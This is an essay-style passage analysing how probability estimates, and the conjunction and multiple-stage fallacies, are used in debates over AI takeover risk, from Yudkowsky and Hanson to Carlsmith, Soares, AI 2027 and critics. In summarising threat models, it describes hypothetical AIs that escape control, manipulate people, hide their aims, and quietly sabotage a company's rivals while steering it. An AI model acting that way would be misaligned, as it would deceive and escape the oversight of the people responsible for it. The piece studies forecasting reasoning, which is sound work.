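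Yudkowsky then applies the idea to the speed of a takeoff. On a processor that performs two billion operations a second, 10¹⁵ sequential operations take about six days and 10¹⁹ take about 160 years. He argues that the range between these numbers is narrow, so an AI that takes off at all will probably need less than a week or more than a century. A faster AI would overtake one that needed more than a century.

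He calls this a naive version of the argument, and it is, because lottery combinations are equally likely but nothing similar is known about the number of operations a takeoff needs. If every power of ten from 10⁵ to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely, the gap covers a tenth of the range, but if the range is 10¹³ to 10²¹, it covers half. The conclusion depends almost entirely on a choice of range that Yudkowsky doesn't defend.

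A commenter called Phil complained more generally that he and others kept saying outcomes other than FOOM were possible, and Yudkowsky kept answering that FOOM was possible, as if that made it inevitable. This is a fair criticism of the post, which gives no probabilities for its reasons. Listing several reasons, any one of which would be enough, doesn't by itself make the conclusion likely, and the same applies to the chapter's list of extinction risks.

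A reply, evidently from Hanson, put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world and killing or enslaving everyone at under 1%, and added that even 1% would be serious. This scenario is narrower than FOOM because it also requires the AI to be hostile or indifferent to people, so the two sides weren't always estimating the same thing.

Yudkowsky did bet on one of his beliefs. Another commenter predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without any attention to making it safe, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky accepted $10 upfront and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for him if the probability that such an AI is built *and* the world survives is below 1%. He could have thought the probability was that low because he was nearly certain of disaster or because he doubted that anyone would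 build the AI, but the comments suggest he almost certainly expected disaster. Hanson and Yudkowsky later included the post in a book of their debate.

### The 2009 talk and the Singularity Institute's forecasts

Yudkowsky presented much of the chapter's material in "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", a short talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, covered the event on its blog. Its reporter thought the conjunction fallacy was a ridiculous example, because "plausible" doesn't mean "probable". The reporter considered it entirely rational for people to be more willing to believe that something happened when they hear a reason for it.

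The difference between the two words can't explain the experiments in which people chose between bets. The point about reasons is better, but it applies to somebody who learns that the Soviet Union *has* invaded Poland, and who should then raise their estimate of a diplomatic break. The Istanbul forecasters hadn't been told of an invasion, so they had to estimate the chance of that as well.

The reporter also objected to Yudkowsky's complaint that America spends millions on football and very little on existential threats. He or she argued that people disagree about what the threats are, and that a society that spent everything on survival would forget what it was surviving for. This dispute is about values and doesn't affect the argument about probability.

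Meanwhile, the institute was trying to build the lesson into a forecasting tool. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a website that helped people work out when they expected AI to arrive. They complained that the best-known futurists concentrate on one scenario, and that even experts put too much confidence in scenarios that are easy to picture. They cited Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper in support. They also cited Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, but not the one on biases.

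A visitor to the site entered a separate probability distribution for each of several questions, such as how long computing would keep getting cheaper, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war would intervene. The software then combined the answers. The site also listed experts' estimates, so a visitor who knew nothing about nuclear risk could use one of those. According to Rayhawk and colleagues, many users found that the future they considered most typical had less than half of their total probability. They give no numbers, but this is easy to believe, since a typical future happens only if the most likely answer to every question is right.

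The software does the multiplying, which removes the error people made in the marble bets. It can't correct bad answers to the separate questions, and those errors can build up, which is the worry behind the multiple-stage fallacy. The institute also fixed the model's structure in advance, so users could change the probabilities but couldn't add a route to AI that the designers hadn't thought of.

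Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the approach in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a survey article for an academic book on the singularity. An intelligence explosion is a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to AI far more capable than humanity as a whole. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* (2011), Muehlhauser and Salamon began by agreeing with sceptics who distrust detailed storytelling about the future, so they did not assume that computer hardware would keep improving at its historical rate or that better hardware would automatically bring better software. They argued that an intelligence explosion might still have a fair probability because, like the evolution of eyes, it could come about in many ways. They called it a "disjunctive" event and wrote that people underestimate how likely such events are.

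Muehlhauser's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* kept the argument but replaced "disjunctive" events with "convergent outcomes". He wrote that a detailed story would probably turn an improbable "if" into a supposed fact, a mistake described by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. Both drafts cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 review for the claim that people underestimate how likely such outcomes are, but neither cites Yudkowsky's chapter on biases.

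The citation supports this claim no better than it supported the chapter's claim about extinction, because the people in the marble bets knew the odds. The comparison with eyes is also generous, because eyes have evolved and nobody had observed an intelligence explosion. To show that careful forecasting is possible, the first draft described three successes, including Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Commenters replied that Arrhenius had been lucky, and that anyone can find a few good predictions among many bad ones.

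The second draft describes several routes to human-level AI, including programs that their designers understand, messier systems that they don't, and computer copies of a human brain. But having many routes doesn't make the later steps more likely. In January 2011, Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* had divided the argument into three stages: people build computers at least as intelligent as humans, these computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and the world becomes unrecognisable as a result. If the first stage has a probability of 90%, and the next two have 50% each given the ones before, the probability of all three is about 23%. Certainty about the first stage would raise that only to 25%.

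### Critics turn the argument on AI risk

On 14 November 2011, the user XiXiDu made this objection on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. His post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, opens with the passage from Muehlhauser and Salamon's first draft. XiXiDu accepts that AI could be dangerous in many ways, but only given several assumptions that he disputes.

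XiXiDu gives the example of Mary, who is going to buy something at the supermarket. This sounds likely if she will go whenever she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. But she also needs money, the shop has to be open, and she has to be a human rather than a dog, which the example doesn't specify. XiXiDu thinks that terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" hide similar conditions, and that defining the terms properly would reveal them.

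One commenter called the question a false dichotomy, because any claim built from "and", "or" and "not" can be written in either form. This is logically correct. For example, "the shop is open, and Mary is hungry or thirsty" means the same as "the shop is open and Mary is hungry, or the shop is open and Mary is thirsty". The two versions have the same probability, so the form alone can't show whether a risk is large or small.

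The choice of form can still mislead people who do the arithmetic carelessly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI can improve itself explosively. If it can, there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 50%. The chance of at least one happening is then 87.5%, so the overall risk is 17.5%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 20%. When the routes are listed separately, each has an overall probability of 10%. Somebody who treated those three probabilities as independent would get a total risk of 27%, which is impossible because all three routes depend on the same 20% chance.

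XiXiDu was therefore right that a long list of dangers proves little if every item shares a doubtful assumption, but he didn't show that the shared assumptions were improbable. One commenter quickly listed four conditions and gave each of the first three a probability of 98% or more, which would make the probability of all three about 94%. Another told XiXiDu that if he doubted an inference, he should say how probable he thought it was, perhaps 5%, instead of objecting to speculation in general.

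Part of the dispute was about whether the Singularity Institute was worth funding, which is a different question from how high the risk from AI is. The post quotes Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, who said in June 2011 that the institute's work would be useful only if a large number of questionable things were all true. He also admitted that any prediction can be rephrased to sound like an endless string of conditions. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) likewise called the case for AI risk "strongly conjunctive" while asking whether people should donate to the institute. A donation does good only if the danger is real and the institute can reduce it, so it can be a poor use of money even if the risk is high.

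In a companion post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, XiXiDu wrote that most arguments for an intelligence explosion are appealing only because they are vague. Yudkowsky had made nearly the opposite complaint about futurists, that their stories appeal because they are detailed. Both can be true, since detail makes a story vivid and vagueness hides its assumptions. XiXiDu tried to supply the missing detail, arguing for instance that an AI without advanced nanotechnology would depend on slow human factories to expand its hardware. He also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter replied that one now had.

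### Sotala's alternative routes

Kaj Sotala, who wrote a summary for the book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, addressed the criticism that an AI takeover requires a long series of events. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) described four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Someone might discover how to run AI on hardware that was already plentiful, so that thousands or millions of copies appeared at once. AIs might design ever faster computers for themselves, or ever more intelligent successors. Or people might hand over more and more work to AI because it was cheaper, until AI ran large parts of society.

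In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala agreed with critics that the standard story is a very specific scenario with "lots of burdensome details". In that story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The phrase "burdensome details" comes from the title of Yudkowsky's 2007 post, so this is one of the clearest signs of his influence, though the influence came through the post rather than the chapter.

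Sotala's answer, developed at length in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), was to look for alternatives at each step. An AI doesn't need to be superintelligent at everything if it is good enough at hacking, manipulating people or making biological weapons. It doesn't need to escape if its owners release it to make money, or if a company follows its advice so reliably that it is in charge in practice. It might also act before it is sure to win, because a rival AI could move first.

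Alternatives of this kind can make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose the catastrophe requires three independent steps, and each can happen in only one way, with a probability of 30%. The catastrophe then has a probability of 2.7%. If each step can instead happen in three independent ways, each with a probability of 30%, every step has a probability of about 66% and the catastrophe about 28%. The argument is still a conjunction, because all three steps are necessary.

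The real gain is probably smaller, because Sotala's routes aren't independent. He notes that plentiful hardware could help AIs design faster computers, which could help them design more intelligent successors. He shows that a disaster could happen in ways other than the standard story, but he assigns no probabilities, so his work doesn't establish how likely a disaster is.

Besides an AI that can dominate the world completely, Sotala also considers one that can only do catastrophic damage, which he defines as serious harm on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. A catastrophe of at least that size is more probable than extinction because it includes extinction, so an estimate for one isn't an estimate for the other. Sotala gives a reason to care about both: a smaller disaster could weaken the institutions that might have prevented a larger one.

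Sotala's examples are again detailed stories. In one, Google follows a strategic AI's advice until the company has become too powerful to stop, while the AI quietly sabotages its competitors. Sotala presents this as one combination of possibilities among many, which is how Richard had said in 2007 that people should read such stories. When LessWrong users discussed the 2016 series in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a sceptic told Sotala that he had still left out many necessary conditions. All four of Sotala's routes lead to disaster only if somebody has built a general AI and that AI acts against human interests, and adding routes to power doesn't make either condition more likely.

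## The dispute over multiplied probabilities and detailed scenarios, 2016 to 2026

A sceptic can abuse the conjunction rule to make almost any forecast look hopeless by splitting it into steps, giving each step a modest probability, and multiplying the probabilities. In a Facebook post, *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2016) criticised people who do this in the name of avoiding the conjunction fallacy. He had previously called their mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", a phrase Loosemore had used against him ten years earlier.

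### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% (0.5⁶) for all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

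This doesn't show that 2% was too low in August 2015, and Yudkowsky allows that a low figure might not have been crazy. A 2.7% chance of Trump passing the first four stages and a 74% chance of him then passing the rest would also give 2%. But the markets do contradict Silver's choice to give the late stages the same odds as the early ones. A candidate who has already won several primaries is probably stronger than he looked the summer before.

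Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. Suppose somebody in 2015 thought Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Each stage taken alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives about 2%. The right answer is about 27%, because there is a 50% chance that he is strong, and a strong candidate passes all six stages 53% of the time. After four successes he is almost certainly strong, so his chance of passing the last two is about 81%. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule may not be enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

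He describes two other faults. People forget that an event may be able to happen without one of the stages, though he doesn't think this mattered much for Silver. They also avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can add stages. A person who never goes above 90% for a stage can't give a ten-stage event more than 35%, however likely it is.

Yudkowsky writes that he has never used this style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else use it. This is hard to reconcile with his advice in *Burdensome Details* to add up absurdities in bits, which amounts to multiplying probabilities.

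His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the others. He also resented the suggestion that he wanted cryonics to fail. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

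One commenter defended part of the criticism. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, and someone would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival. It is hard to adjust some thirty separate estimates to reflect this. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely used this kind of decomposition.

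Kaufman is right about the method. By definition, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), so multiplying accurate conditional probabilities can't give a wrong answer. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" suggests that the mistake is using stages, when it is in the probabilities assigned to them. Silver's estimate didn't violate the conjunction rule either, since his 2% was lower than the probability of every stage.

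The same trick can also raise an estimate. Ten routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of disaster if they are independent, but only 5% if they either all happen or all don't. A forecaster who thinks it arrogant to put any route below 5%, and treats them all as independent, will reach 90% after listing 45 of them. Unpacking makes this worse, because listing causes tends to raise people's estimates before anybody combines them.

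### Carlsmith's six premises

Both kinds of error came up in an exchange about AI in 2021. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the resulting 5% was much too low and gave his own quick figures for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021).

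| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at important tasks, makes plans and understands the value of power | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
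| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

Carlsmith anticipated the objection. He cites Yudkowsky and Kaufman, and warns that people may not adjust enough for the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones, and that extra premises tend to lower the product. But he notes that an argument with very few premises can hide conditions. He also says that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so the product is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two. With low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures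 for the premises.

Soares argued that Carlsmith's multi-step format had largely produced his 5% estimate. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, they drift towards 50% on each, and the product of n steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Soares suspected himself of the same bias, because he got 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with six premises.

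The pull towards the middle is a real danger, but Carlsmith's 5% is weak evidence of it. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, whereas drift alone would have raised it to 12.5%. This is only a limited defence, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith is also about particular premises. Soares's figures for the third and fifth premises are each more than twice Carlsmith's, and together they account for a factor of about five in a total gap of about thirteen.

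Soares and Carlsmith argued directly about the fifth premise. Soares thought few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the world would rarely get such a warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get, as he thought they had with COVID. Carlsmith pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after much smaller disasters, and thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would bring an extreme worldwide backlash. Splitting the argument into premises made this disagreement easier to find but didn't cause it.

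Carlsmith replied that multiplying is right for claims that really are conjunctions, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill lies in choosing steps that match the real uncertainties. If several steps depend on one underlying fact, such as whether Trump is an effective campaigner, that fact should be a premise.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had treated only catastrophe as requiring several conditions to hold together. One could equally say that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Cautious-looking estimates of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that survival probably doesn't require all three. If humanity still had a 20% chance when one or more was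 missing, its overall chance would rise to 38%.

### Ruin as the default

The next year Soares, writing as So8res (2022), argued for ruin at greater length in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in our lifetimes above 90%. He listed many things that have to go right, from leading organisations having enough time to researchers seeing every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and inferred that there are many ways to reach ruin and few to survive. The argument has the same form as the chapter's claim that extinction is disjunctive, but with failures of AI safety in place of nuclear wars and asteroids.

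He then raised the opposite objection himself, the "dual fallacy" of multiplying low chances of success as if they were independent. He agreed that they are correlated, because a civilisation able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. However many problems he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

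This is a good answer to the charge of bad arithmetic, but it makes the list much less important. If nearly everything depends on competence, the 90% rests on Soares's low estimate of competence, and his main evidence is the American government's response to COVID. A commenter called titotal pointed out that the post also assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is poor compared with what machines could achieve. He may be right, but that claim needs its own probability, which can't be estimated by listing more ways for alignment to fail.

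*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model and Soares as its example of a disjunctive one. It describes both types as simplifications, since a real disaster can combine them. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how large the probabilities are and how much they depend on each other, but neither broke the conjunction rule.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in an engaging style. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) sums up the story's two endings as utopia (from an American perspective) and annihilation.

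The AI 2027 scenario is a good test of the chapter's warning about vivid detail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, compared it to a thriller in his May 2025 critique, *The "AI 2027" Scenario*. He said it reminded him of the Linda problem, since people love concrete scenarios but are bad at judging their probability. He also complained that its creators gave no probabilities for other outcomes.

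The creators called the scenario their best guess, but a best guess can be very improbable. With the green and red die from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the most likely exact sequence of 20 rolls is 20 greens, which has a probability of about 0.03%. Calling a story the most likely single course of events therefore doesn't violate the conjunction rule. A reader would violate it by thinking the whole story more probable than one of its parts, such as superhuman AI programmers by 2027. Some readers may well have thought this, but Marcus doesn't show that they did. He is really criticizing the scenario's effect on readers' judgment, because he thinks the storytelling makes the outcome seem more likely than the evidence supports.

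The reasons Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave for writing a single concrete story don't require it to be probable. Working through a whole sequence helps them notice questions they would otherwise miss, and specific predictions let people check later who was right. Stories like this tend to place events too early, because each step can be likely to happen on time even when a delay somewhere is very likely. When they published the story, the authors acknowledged that their median dates were somewhat later than the ones in it.

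Marcus made the opposite mistake. He assumed that the dark ending required eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, a figure he called generous, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that the chance of such an ending within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero", and that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

He assumed independence for simplicity, but he had just argued that every later step depends on AI first becoming great at AI research. If that step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance given the ones before, the total is about 0.04%, which is ten million times higher than his. His figure also covers only the exact sequence he described, and AI could replace humanity by another route or by the same route with one step missing. This is a nearly pure example of the multiple-stage fallacy. It is again an error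 of judgment and not a violation of the conjunction rule, since his answer is well below 5%.

Marcus has a stronger point about dates. If one step is late, all the later ones are late too, and he noted that only one of the forecasters consulted for the project gave superhuman programming at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. But the catastrophe would still matter if it came late. He also expected research agents to remain little more than demonstrations for years. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so that step came much sooner than he predicted, whether or not it arrived by late 2025, as the story had it.

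Another objection to relying on one story is that it can lead to bad policy even if the story is plausible. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 blog post, considers several scenarios because a remedy for one can make another worse. For instance, restricting access to the strongest models may keep them away from dangerous people, but it also gives more power to those who control them. Adding probabilities to a single scenario wouldn't reveal this trade-off.

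### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is their prediction of what would happen if anyone built superhuman AI with anything like current methods. They consider this outcome easy to predict, but not how or when it would happen. They compare this to chess, where a spectator can be confident that a strong program will beat an amateur without being able to predict the moves. Part of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable to illustrate one way it could happen.

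This separation is sound because the outcome includes every route to it, so it can be nearly certain even if each particular story is very unlikely. Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning against Kurzweil in 2006. But this reasoning shows only that high confidence is possible. Confidence about chess comes from an enormous number of games, and there is no such record of superhuman AIs taking over a planet.

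The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar complaint in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He argued that a story in which something happens shows that it isn't logically impossible, and no more than that. He then listed five ways in which humanity might escape, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

- nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%);
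- ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%);
- researchers find better methods of alignment (70%);
- near misses frighten people into shutting the AI down (60%);
- the AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Disaster requires all five escapes to fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He first gave the last escape a 30% chance, but lowered it after learning that advanced models might soon run on a personal computer. He thinks the remaining risk is appalling, and adds about 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

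The book's title is conditional, so the first of these escapes isn't evidence against it. Leaving out that escape makes little difference, because the other four give 2.9%. The disagreement is almost entirely about what would happen after somebody built the AI.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in early 2026 that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had already defended himself by saying that his estimates were conditional, and that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply. Harms agreed that stages are sometimes useful, but answered that calling an estimate conditional doesn't make it conditional. He objected especially to taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning presuming general uncertainty and ignoring the details of the case. Somebody who knew nothing about 2093 might find a 99% chance of surviving AI that year reasonable, but the same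 figure applied to every year for a century gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

Harms is most convincing about the two escapes that involve alignment. If ordinary training has failed, some of the reasons for expecting other methods to work are probably wrong too. People are probably also less likely to notice the danger in time, because training may have failed by producing AIs that hide their aims. If better methods then have a 40% chance instead of 70%, and a shutdown 40% instead of 60%, the total rises from 2.6% to 7.8%. This triples the risk but leaves it far below the near-certainty of the book's title.

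Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, such as a single rogue AI among many safe ones, or people gradually losing control through competition. These could raise the total, though he doesn't say by how much. He adds that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is mistaken, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone so confident. On that view, the authors' certainty rests mainly on their years of failed attempts to find a solution, which a reader can't easily check.

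Neither side has broken the conjunction rule. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% is lower than the chance of any of the five failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the story of Sable is more probable than extinction. A commenter on the review suspected an error of method in a separate illustration, where Bentham's Bulldog had said that five stages, each with a 90% chance of going wrong, give a 59% chance that all five do. The commenter replied that mistakes in the five estimates would be correlated. The 59% is exactly right if each 90% is conditional on the earlier stages going wrong, but otherwise the answer could be anything from 50% to 90%.

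Philosophers have had much the same argument in a journal. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* responds to Cappelen and colleagues, who identify four "survival stories": scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans it, AI's goals don't lead it to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to these stories as "structurally independent". Even if the challenges are independent, the stories' chances of success may not be. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the risk to humanity is about 6% when the four are independent and 50% when they all succeed or fail together.

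Rory Svarc doesn't dispute the multiplication, but he argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't given good enough reasons to doubt the story about goals. He writes that countries also have long-term aims that conflict with those of many people, and that this alone doesn't give us reason to expect them to destroy humanity. An AI might seek some power without pursuing it regardless of the consequences, just as a father needs some resources to care for his children but doesn't always benefit from pursuing more.
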